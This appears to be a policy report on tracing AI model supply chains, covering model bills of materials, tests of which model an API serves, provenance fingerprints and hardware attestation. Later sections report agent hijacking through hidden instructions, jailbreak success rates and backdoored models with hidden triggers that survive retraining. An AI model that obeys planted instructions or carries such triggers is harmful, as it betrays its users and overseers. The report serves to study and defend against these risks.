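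They acknowledge that "trusted" in their scheme does not mean secure, because the scheme assumes that signers are honest and have protected their keys. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw signatures after someone discovers that a dataset was bad. For very large datasets they suggest signing only samples, so an attacker might tamper only with the unsigned data. Their four worked cases cover training data and tampering but not a company that retrains someone else's model. If Larkfield had signed nothing, the integrator could sign only for what it had downloaded and what it did afterwards. The same would be true of every product built on Heron.

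### What European law requires developers to pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models. The documentation must cover the model's size and design, its licence, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. It should enable the companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties.

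The required contents do not expressly include the name of a base model. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a documentation form with a field for this, but some of the form's entries go only to regulators. The Act also exempts developers that release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and design, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The Act might therefore not require Larkfield to give the integrator any documentation.

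A company that retrains a model can itself become the model's provider. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, this generally happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor's training of Composer 2 would be well over that threshold, if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model. A company that fine-tuned Heron for a weekend would be far below it and would not take on a provider's duties, even though Larkfield did a much larger share of the work on its product than Moonshot did on Composer 2.

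This documentation also need not reach the agency, because Article 53 requires Marlow to tell the integrator about Osprey but does not require the integrator to tell its customers. Morgan Lewis notes that sellers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to give their customers information similar to an SBOM once that part of the Act takes effect. A system that helps decide who receives a pension could be high-risk, but a coding assistant usually would not be.

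### How complete are the records?

Published model documentation has large gaps. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied about 75,000 models on Hugging Face and found that fewer than half had a model card, though those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers described training most often, which is encouraging because they would normally name a base model there. They seldom filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation. The data is from 2022, and Hugging Face has grown a great deal since, so the proportions may be quite different now.

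The largest developers are not necessarily more open. Companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by university researchers. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

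Automatic tools can't fill these gaps. A program that generates an AIBOM from a model card can copy the base model's name if the developer gave it, but otherwise has little information to use. Even for ordinary software, such tools are unreliable. Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found inconsistent lists and missing components. Those generators read package files in a standard format, whereas model cards are mostly prose.

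Incomplete lists weaken one of the main uses of a bill of materials. CISA wants buyers to be able to rule out a newly discovered flaw if the faulty component isn't on a product's list. For AI models, this would often be a mistake. If an AIBOM doesn't list DeepSeek, the product may contain no DeepSeek weights, or someone earlier in the supply chain may have failed to disclose them.

Some developers will leave fields empty on purpose. The Institute concedes that many of the largest developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information will often be missing for the most widely used models. It would keep the fields anyway and have sellers record the gap, hoping that empty entries become embarrassing. This might work on a small integrator that badly wants a federal contract, but if Marlow made one of the two or three best models available, it could probably wait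 until the agency gave in.

Vendors also have a better reason to keep training data secret than to keep a base model secret. A competitor could learn something valuable from a detailed account of how Marlow selected its data, but much less from the name of a base model. Cursor lost no obvious technical advantage when a user discovered that its model was built on Kimi K2.5. An agency could therefore accept "withheld" for training data but not for the base model.

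Even a complete AIBOM goes out of date. CISA wants a new SBOM with every software update, but recognises that online services change so often that the lists could overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests letting customers fetch a current snapshot through an API. That would suit CodeReader, since the integrator could update the snapshot whenever it switched models. But the integrator could not update the snapshot when Marlow replaced Osprey without telling it.

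### What happens if the seller lies?

An AIBOM is the seller's own account of its product. A digital signature doesn't prove that the account is accurate, because the seller can sign a false list. CISA's minimum elements don't cover accuracy, and CISA suggests that buyers use other tools to look for unlisted components. For models, those tools are the outside tests described in the next section.

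Proponents answer that a false entry has legal consequences. The Institute argues that if the integrator wrote that it had trained CodeReader-M from scratch and the agency later found Heron's weights in it, the discrepancy could itself be a breach of contract. The agency would not have to show that Heron had done any harm. The government could also sue under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly or recklessly makes false statements to get paid.

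The threat of a lawsuit should work well against a company in Cursor's position, which knows what base model it used. If a federal contract included a field for lineage, the company would have to tell the truth, refuse to answer, or risk a lawsuit by lying. Composer 2 showed how quickly users can find out which base model a company used.

Liability is much less effective against a seller that honestly doesn't know the answers. A reseller can write "unknown" beside every difficult question and will rarely face a claim for it. Agencies can decide in advance which questions may be answered that way. An agency might accept "unknown" for Heron's training data but buy CodeReader only if some company in the chain was willing to sign a statement identifying the base model.

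The other reply is that even imperfect lists save time in an emergency. CISA expects organisations with SBOMs to respond significantly faster to a new flaw because they can search them for the flawed component, though it gives no figures. Defenders had no SBOMs to search after the Log4j flaw became public. AIBOMs would also have helped agencies when DHS told them to remove products built on DeepSeek. An official could have searched the lists in an afternoon, removed the products whose lists named DeepSeek and then questioned the sellers who had written "unknown".

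That only works if agencies have collected the lists beforehand, and OMB has left this to each agency. Under the Institute's demand-side approach, sellers would keep the lists, so an agency with 500 suppliers would have to send 500 questions and wait for the answers. It would still know whom to ask, and each supplier's contract would require it to have an answer ready.

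## Testing which model a product runs

A seller can leave the base model out of an AIBOM, and a host can switch models the day after the seller writes one. An agency that doubts the paperwork can test the product by sending it requests and studying the answers. If Northgate, the hosting company, charges for Larkfield's Heron but might be running something cheaper, the agency needs to test whether the product runs exactly that model. If officials have excluded Heron and want to find products that contain a retrained version, they need a different test, one that checks whether a model was made from Heron. CaseReader's model would fail the first test even though the integrator made it from Heron.

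### Is it the advertised model?

Asking a model for its name does very little to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models about themselves 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name, such as Gemma, and a developer. Fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right. The seller can also influence these answers.

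The auditor also can't rely on checking that the host's answers are identical to a trusted copy's. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so even a single copy gives different answers to the same question. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 questions to various hosts and to their own copies of two models. The answers still never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in chips and software.

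An auditor therefore has to compare many answers at once. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The null hypothesis is that the host and the trusted copy draw their answers from the same probability distribution, which means both would give any particular answer to a prompt equally often. The auditor keeps this hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong.

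The auditor sends 25 prompts to the host and to the trusted copy, about ten times each. Each prompt is the start of a Wikipedia paragraph for the model to continue. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic combines three averages:

difference = (similarity within the copy's answers) + (similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

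Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. The test adds these two averages, then subtracts twice the average agreement between an answer from the copy and an answer from the host. If that agreement is also 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If it is only 7, the result is 12 + 12 − 14 = 10, and the host is probably running something else. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

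Chance alone will usually produce some difference. To find out how much, the auditor takes both sets of answers from the trusted copy, calculates the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. For a rate of 5%, the auditor flags a host only if its difference is larger than 95% of those from the trusted copy. The test's power, its chance of catching a real difference, depends on what the host has changed. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. Working with characters instead of tokens, they caught nearly every swap between different models, but only 75% of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

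"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 services from nine companies, all selling Meta's Llama models. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tests flagged 11 services, including all of Perplexity's, because their output differed from that of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The output of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from that of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was, though this doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, and states that the team told no host about the results before publication.

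Cai and colleagues compared this test with other methods, mostly on the difficult task of detecting a compressed copy of the advertised model.

| Method | What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Writing style | About 50% accuracy, no better than tossing a coin |
| Benchmark | Exam scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its compressed version 77.8% |
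| Model equality test | The distribution of answers | Close to chance when the compressed model gave only 20% of the answers |
| Log probabilities | The probability the model gave each token | The strongest of the four, but the host must supply the probabilities and the auditor needs the weights |

Compression is a hard case, but the same kind of classifier reached about 98% accuracy on models from different families in earlier research. Tests that use log probabilities are practical only with some hosts. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock supplied log probabilities.

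### Audits of model sellers

The worst results come from unofficial sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers do not offer it. The study found 17 of these sellers in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals whose identity nobody could verify.

The researchers bought eight models from each of three popular sellers and tested them with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 services, the best match was a different model from the one advertised. Two sellers' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China, and one seller's "GPT-4o mini" looked like the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

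Some of the 11 are probably harmless or mistaken. Two matched a larger model than the customer had paid for, and a seller has little reason to give away a more expensive product. Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on six services they had set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. The model equality test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%.

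An agency that checks only a model's identity could still approve a service that performs much worse than the developer's own. All three sellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The study doesn't establish why.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through a single connection. They trained a classifier on answers from the developers' own services, and it recognised 97% of the GPT-5 answers from OpenAI's service. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, depending on the gateway. The study doesn't name the gateways, and its results apply only to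 the period of testing.

Neither study provides much evidence about the large cloud companies that federal agencies normally use. An agency that orders Claude through Carahsoft is not buying in this market. But a small software firm three subcontracts below the agency might use a cheap gateway, and the agency would have no record of it.

### Allowing for honest differences

An auditor who treats every difference in output as evidence of a replaced model will accuse many honest hosts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models to produce random numbers and strings, because each model's answers follow their own patterns. They flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts selling the same model, and attributed them to compression and software. An agency might want to know about such differences, but they do not show that a host has replaced the model.

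*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem by widening the null hypothesis to count a host as honest if it runs the advertised model with any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. A host may, for example, make the text more or less varied, discourage repetition or add its own standing instructions. Such settings tend to shift all of a host's answers a little, whereas a substitute model that handles one request in ten leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very odd.

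The test first measures how surprising each answer is to the advertised model. A token's surprise is high when the model gave it a low probability. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model over the answer and calculates:

score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Next, the auditor adjusts the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its text is, until the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings cause. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if the count exceeds a limit. In the main tests of 200 requests, that limit was between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

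The researchers tried this on 26 honest services selling a Qwen or a Gemma model. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, within the 10% they had allowed. They then created dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, a test of 200 requests caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one chip. The test is good enough to check whether the pensions agency's assistant is secretly sending every tenth file to a cheaper model.

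The test is much less effective when the two models are closely related. In one of the 16 combinations, the previous version of Qwen replaced the current one on long answers, and the test caught only 7% of cases even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The 26 honest services exclude ten that compressed the model heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the temperature setting. The test flagged one of those ten up to 99% of the time, so an agency should ask a host about its settings before accusing it of substituting a model.

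*API-TAIL* also requires the advertised model's weights. An agency could use it to check a host that sells Heron, if Larkfield has published the weights, but not a host that sells Claude. For a closed model, the agency can compare the host's answers with those from the developer's own service, as the audits of unofficial sellers did.

### Was it made from an excluded model?

These tests can show that CaseReader's model differs from Heron, which nobody disputes, but none can show that it came from Heron. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples. To find an excluded model inside other products, an auditor needs a test that allows for differences and measures the remaining similarity.

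*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only a model's answers. It works because fine-tuning seldom changes everything about a model. If the auditor suspected that CaseReader came from Heron, the test would go as follows.

1. The auditor prepares up to 3,000 unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it in the same way.
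2. The auditor sends each sentence to CaseReader's model and to Heron, and records how often both choose the same next token.
3. The auditor does the same with control models, which do similar work to Heron but are not ancestors of CaseReader's model. This shows how often CaseReader's model agrees with models it did not come from.
4. The auditor concludes that CaseReader came from Heron only if it agrees with Heron significantly more often than with every control.

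Suppose CaseReader's model agrees with Heron on 52% of the sentences and with the closest control on 36%. With 3,000 sentences, chance would almost never produce such a large gap. If the figures were 37% and 36%, the auditor couldn't conclude anything. Each extra control adds another opportunity for a fluke, so the test requires stronger evidence when there are more of them, to keep the total risk of a fluke at 5%.

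If the auditor has no particular parent in mind, the test compares the product with a set of possible parents and identifies the most similar one, provided it is significantly more similar than all the others. Nikolić and colleagues used this harder version for their main results, testing it on two collections from Hugging Face with more than 600 models in total. One had ten base models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them, and the other had 57 smaller base models and 383 known parent-child pairs.

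When the test identified a parent model, it was right 90–95% of the time (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives (its recall). Using more sentences improved recall but reduced precision, because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances between models that were not parent and child. Precision also depended on good controls. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other.

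These are strong results for a test that needs no access to the weights, but they come from easier conditions than an agency would face. The largest models tested had about 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K2.5's. The researchers also questioned the models directly, whereas an agency often has only a finished product that adds its own instructions and documents to every request. Most of the models were derivatives, which makes high precision much easier to achieve.

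### Fingerprints after heavy retraining

An auditor who can obtain the weights can compare them directly or look for a fingerprint, a pattern that should survive later training. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports the scores two older methods gave to six models that different developers made from Llama 2 7B. A score of 1 means the method found no difference from the original.

| Model | Tokens of further training | Score from weights | Score from outputs |
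|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Both methods would easily identify a model that an integrator had fine-tuned briefly, but their results are much less convincing after retraining on the scale of Cursor's. A score of 0.51 might still be good evidence if unrelated models score close to zero, but the auditor would have to show that first.

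Newer methods seem to work better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a fingerprint whose score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a request, and tests it on 76 models derived from seven bases, with up to 70 billion parameters. Similarity to the base was highest for compressed models and lowest for merged ones. The people who designed each fingerprint also chose its tests, so an agency should wait for others to repeat the tests before relying on the scores.

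A developer can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the fingerprints survived three passes of fine-tuning in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, though the experiment used only ten copies of each model. Such a fingerprint could help Larkfield prove that someone had copied Heron. It would help DHS find DeepSeek's models only if DeepSeek had planted one and was willing to explain how to read it.

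More fundamentally, models can resemble each other without being related. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained two unrelated base models on children's stories and on computer code. Existing fingerprints mostly tracked the subject of this training rather than the model's ancestry. Two legal assistants could therefore look related simply because both were trained on a lot of case law.

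Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found something similar when they compared the words that different models were likely to produce. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from the same base averaged only 0.39. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the figures were 0.35 and 0.33. Models with no known connection scored much lower, so the method does detect some relationship, but it can't reliably tell whether two models came from the same base model or were trained separately on the same data.

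Distilled models raise another difficulty. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect model-specific traces in distilled models' writing, though altering the wording weakened them. Wu and colleagues tested five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and ranked the correct base model among the top two candidates every time, but first only once (an average rank of 1.8). Those base models were the ones DeepSeek had retrained, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so an official enforcing the DeepSeek order could run this test correctly and get Alibaba's name instead of DeepSeek's.

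### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if what it looks for is rare. Suppose agencies use 1,000 AI products, 40 of which contain a model derived from an excluded one. An auditor who tests them all with a method that has 85% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would expect to flag 34 of those 40 products, along with 48 of the other 960. These rates are illustrative, though the recall is in the middle of the range Nikolić and colleagues reported.

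| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the excluded model | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Not derived from it | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Only 34 of the 82 flags (41%) are right. The auditor's test is good, but products that don't run the listed model outnumber those that do by 24 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. If the government blacklisted every flagged product, it would catch 34 products that run the model, miss six, and wrongly punish 48 sellers.

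The published study's precision of 90–95% is consistent with this, because precision depends on the share of tested models that are derivatives, and that share was much higher in the study than an agency should expect to find. Other research collections have the same limitation. LeafBench, described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), contains 149 versions of models built on seven well-known bases. It is useful for comparing methods, but an agency can't use it to estimate how common derivatives are among its own suppliers.

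A 41% chance is still a good reason to investigate, since it is about ten times the starting 4%. The agency could ask the 82 sellers for their training records and a signed statement naming the base model. It could also run a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 29 of the 34 real derivatives and only two or three of the 48 wrongly flagged products, so more than 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But the agency would have missed 11 of the original 40 derivatives.

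It is hard to design a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. If a legal assistant was first flagged because it was trained on the same cases as Heron, a similar test would probably flag it again. Repeating the first test with new sentences would mainly correct for chance errors, so a useful second test would examine something different, such as the weights or the tokenizer.

A pass is more informative than a flag here. Of the 918 products that the test did not flag, 912 are clean. An agency with a small staff could reasonably use the test to decide which sellers to question first, as long as it still considered other evidence about products that passed.

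All of these figures assume that sellers are not trying to defeat the test. A dishonest seller can make most outside tests less reliable, and Nikolić and colleagues limit their claims to companies that don't try to do this. Cai and colleagues concluded that no outside test they knew of would reliably catch a determined host. The published error rates are therefore least reliable for the sellers most worth catching.

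### Evidence from inside the system

An auditor with some access to the host's computers can rely less on the product's answers. The simplest evidence is a signed hash of the weights, which can show that Northgate has a genuine copy of Heron. But it doesn't show that Northgate uses that copy to answer the agency's requests, since Northgate could be running a cheaper model on another machine.

Hardware attestation closes most of that gap. Some processors, including recent Nvidia chips for AI, can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that protects the program and its data from the rest of the machine. The hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads, and that software can check the hash of the weights. The chip then signs a report with a key the manufacturer built in, and the agency compares the report with the hashes it expects. The agency no longer has to trust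 Northgate's word, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, with and without the protection, to measure how much it slows a server. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer, and the first token took 9% longer to arrive. A busy host could easily accept a 3% loss. But the largest models run across many chips, and this test can't show how much protection would slow them down.

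The practical requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The host has to own suitable chips, set up the protected environment and agree to supply the reports. Somebody has to publish the correct hashes, and the agency needs to know what the rest of the software does, which is much easier if its code is open. If a product has a router, every server that answers the agency's requests has to supply a report. Otherwise, Heron's server could pass while the tenth file went to a server that supplied no report.

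Attestation suits closed models well because a hash does not reveal the weights. Marlow could publish the hash of each version of Osprey, and the agency's software could refuse to send a file if the hash had changed since the last approval. Marlow could then no longer replace Osprey without the agency noticing, and the integrator would know which version to list in its AIBOM instead of "latest".

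A report from the chip could prove that Northgate is running CodeReader-M 1.3 exactly as the integrator released it. But the hash does not reveal the base model, so the integrator could still have lied about it. To prove which base model it used, the integrator would have to keep signed records of the training or let someone examine the weights.

An auditor with access to the host could compare CodeReader-M's weights with Heron's number by number, check the tokenizer and read the router's logs. This would usually be far more convincing than a test using 3,000 unfinished sentences. But an audit is slow and expensive, companies will want to protect their trade secrets, and the auditor sees only what is on the server during the visit. Attestation can cover the time between visits by showing that the host is still running the weights the auditor examined.

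The FedRAMP assessor who examines CaseReader's server already has some of this access, and could also record the hash of the model's weights and compare the weights with those of any excluded open-weight model. This would take some extra training for the assessor and a few hours of computing.

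## Whether approving a vendor tracks the risk of its product

Suppose an assessor compares the weights on CaseReader's server with Heron's and confirms that one set came from the other. The pensions agency then knows who trained the base model, who retrained it and whose computers run it. Officials who approve or exclude companies by name assume that such names predict how much harm a product could do. That is true for some kinds of harm but not others, because different companies control different kinds.

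### Seven risks and who controls them

| Risk | How it could happen with CaseReader | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign state | The host stores case files in a country whose officials can demand them | Host, and the integrator that chose it |
| Hidden or biased behaviour in the weights | Summaries leave out evidence that favours certain applicants | Larkfield; the integrator, for anything its retraining added |
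| Weak safeguards | The model helps a dishonest employee write false claims | Larkfield trains the refusals; the integrator can remove them or add filters |
| Unsafe configuration and tools | An instruction hidden in a case file makes CaseReader email other files to a stranger | Integrator and agency |
| Unannounced changes | A different model answers on Monday under the same name | Integrator |
| Loss of supply | CaseReader stops working in the week that pensions are due | Integrator and cloud company; Larkfield too, if it kept the weights private |
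| Many products failing together | CaseReader and two rival products misread the same pension rule | Larkfield, if all three use Heron; otherwise nobody alone |

The reseller is named on the order but can do little about any of this except end the subscription. By approving Larkfield, the agency would learn something about the weights and the refusals Larkfield trained into them, but almost nothing about where the case files go or whether CaseReader can send email.

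### A small example of tracking

A vendor list tracks risk if products from the same vendor are about equally risky and risk differs between vendors. Suppose the agency gives four products the same test. Vendor A's two products fail 2% and 10% of the time, and vendor B's fail 4% and 12%. Vendor A looks safer because its average failure rate is 6%, compared with 8% for vendor B.

The squared distances of the products' failure rates from the overall average of 7% add up to 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68. If each product's rate is replaced with its vendor's average, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Differences between vendors therefore account for only 4 of the 68, or about 6%, and the rest comes from differences between products of the same vendor. An agency that approved A and excluded B could end up with the product that fails 10% of the time and lose the one that fails 4% of the time.

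If A's products had failed 2% and 4% of the time and B's 10% and 12%, the variation between vendors would have been 64 of 68, or 94% of the total, and a vendor list would have worked very well. Four products are far too few for a real study, because pairing these four at random would put a third of the variation between vendors on average. The calculation also counts every failure equally, so a flaw that appears once in a million requests but does enormous damage would hardly affect the result.

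Nobody appears to have published this calculation for the products that agencies buy. The closest study is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which splits the variation in 60,112 safety results by model, benchmark and scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. The choice of model explained 1.5% of the variation and the benchmark 15.1%. The scaffold made almost no difference on average, but it changed one DeepSeek model's result on a truthfulness test by as much as 47.5 percentage points.

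The 1.5% figure doesn't mean that the choice of model is unimportant. Each result was a pass or a fail, and individual results vary a great deal whatever the model. If one model fails 2% of the time and another 10%, the second fails five times as often, yet the choice between them explains less than 3% of the variation in individual results. The study does show that the safest model on one benchmark may not be the safest on another, which is a problem for a list with one entry per vendor.

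### What a developer's origin predicts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In some tests, CAISI tried to hijack agents (models that can take actions such as sending email) by hiding instructions in material they read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

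The administration evidently liked the result, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear "that American AI dominates". But a slanted choice of questions could hardly explain a gap between 94% and 8%. A bigger limitation is that CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer, and a ban on all Chinese models needs evidence about the others.

That evidence is mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from another Chinese company. For each scenario, CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist attacks CAISI developed specially for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. An official who assumed GLM-5.2 was as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's models would have been wrong.

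The same official would have been closer to right about safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop this kind of work either.

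Part of the gap in safeguards may come from the way companies sell the models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for public use. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as an agency would if it only downloaded the weights. The comparison is fair because a buyer might use either setup, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. An American host that added a good filter to GLM-5.2 might close some of the gap.

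A developer's record can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### Political bias in the weights

A model's origin is a better guide to how it handles requests about China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical political requests and changed only the setting, from China to a foreign or fictional country. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution about politics would not explain. They were also reluctant to help with peaceful mobilisation in support of the government, which fits the Chinese authorities' worry about organised crowds of any kind. But when the researchers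 compared total refusals by country of origin, the result depended on which models they included.

Other countries' models have political limits too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models by asking them in six languages about political figures. It found refusals and omissions across the models, mostly in ways that suited the provider's home audience.

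The risk also depends on the language of the request. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that summarises pension files in English would rarely encounter this bias, but a foreign ministry that uses a model to read Chinese newspapers might encounter it every day.

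Political bias can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the security company ran DeepSeek-R1's original weights, without DeepSeek's app or API, on 50 programming tasks with various descriptions of the customer. Without a description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

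CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions, so the most striking examples may be partly due to chance. Another AI model graded the code, and a human check of 85 answers found that the grader was 91% accurate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek meant to produce bad code. Training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general.

An American host would not remove this bias, because it is in the weights. CrowdStrike found a similar, often stronger pattern in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1's censorship passes imperfectly to distilled models, and that a simple jailbreak gets around most of that censorship. The DHS order does not make clear whether agencies may use models that other companies distil from DeepSeek, but these results are at least a reason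 to test such models for bias.

### Hidden triggers

A developer could also plant a backdoor by training a model to behave normally until it reads a secret phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from ordinary malware in a model's files, which existing scanners can look for. DHS mentioned malware and "other security vulnerabilities" in one sentence, but a backdoor in the weights is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally in almost any test that doesn't contain the phrase or something close to it. Microsoft also notes that Anthropic's researchers could not remove such behaviour with several kinds of safety training.

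A backdoor may remain after an integrator retrains the model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. After they retrained it to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The retrained model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested only how well it sorted articles would not have noticed the backdoor.

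An auditor who has a model's weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner looks for phrases that take over a model's attention, and exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to repeat the data used to plant the backdoor. Microsoft tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth of Kimi K2.5's size, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of how retraining had changed another model's weights. The backdoor made the second model write code that sent web requests to the wrong computer. The method found no backdoors when the retraining had produced a small add-on instead of changing the whole model.

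The researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all these experiments. The results show that a hidden trigger could survive in a product like CaseReader, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek or anyone else has planted one.

### The same weights in different products

Two hosts can run identical weights and get different results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five popular inference engines, the programs that load a model and produce its answers, while keeping the weights, prompts and chip the same. A small DeepSeek model solved about 78% of a set of school mathematics problems on three of the engines but only 62% on another. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points.

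Those are the extremes, and in half of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst results were no more than 3.2 points apart. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component within a single engine altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers, though a change in wording doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. An agency should expect small differences between hosts and an occasional large one, and it can't tell which it has without testing.

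Hosts also make choices that customers can't see. The French government runs a platform where people compare models, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some hosts may supply the platform with compressed versions without saying so. Li and colleagues found that hosts selling the same open-weight model differed in how much text they accepted, how fast they answered and how they reported errors. If CaseReader moved to a host that accepted less text, it might lose the end of a long case file and still produce a fluent summary of the rest.

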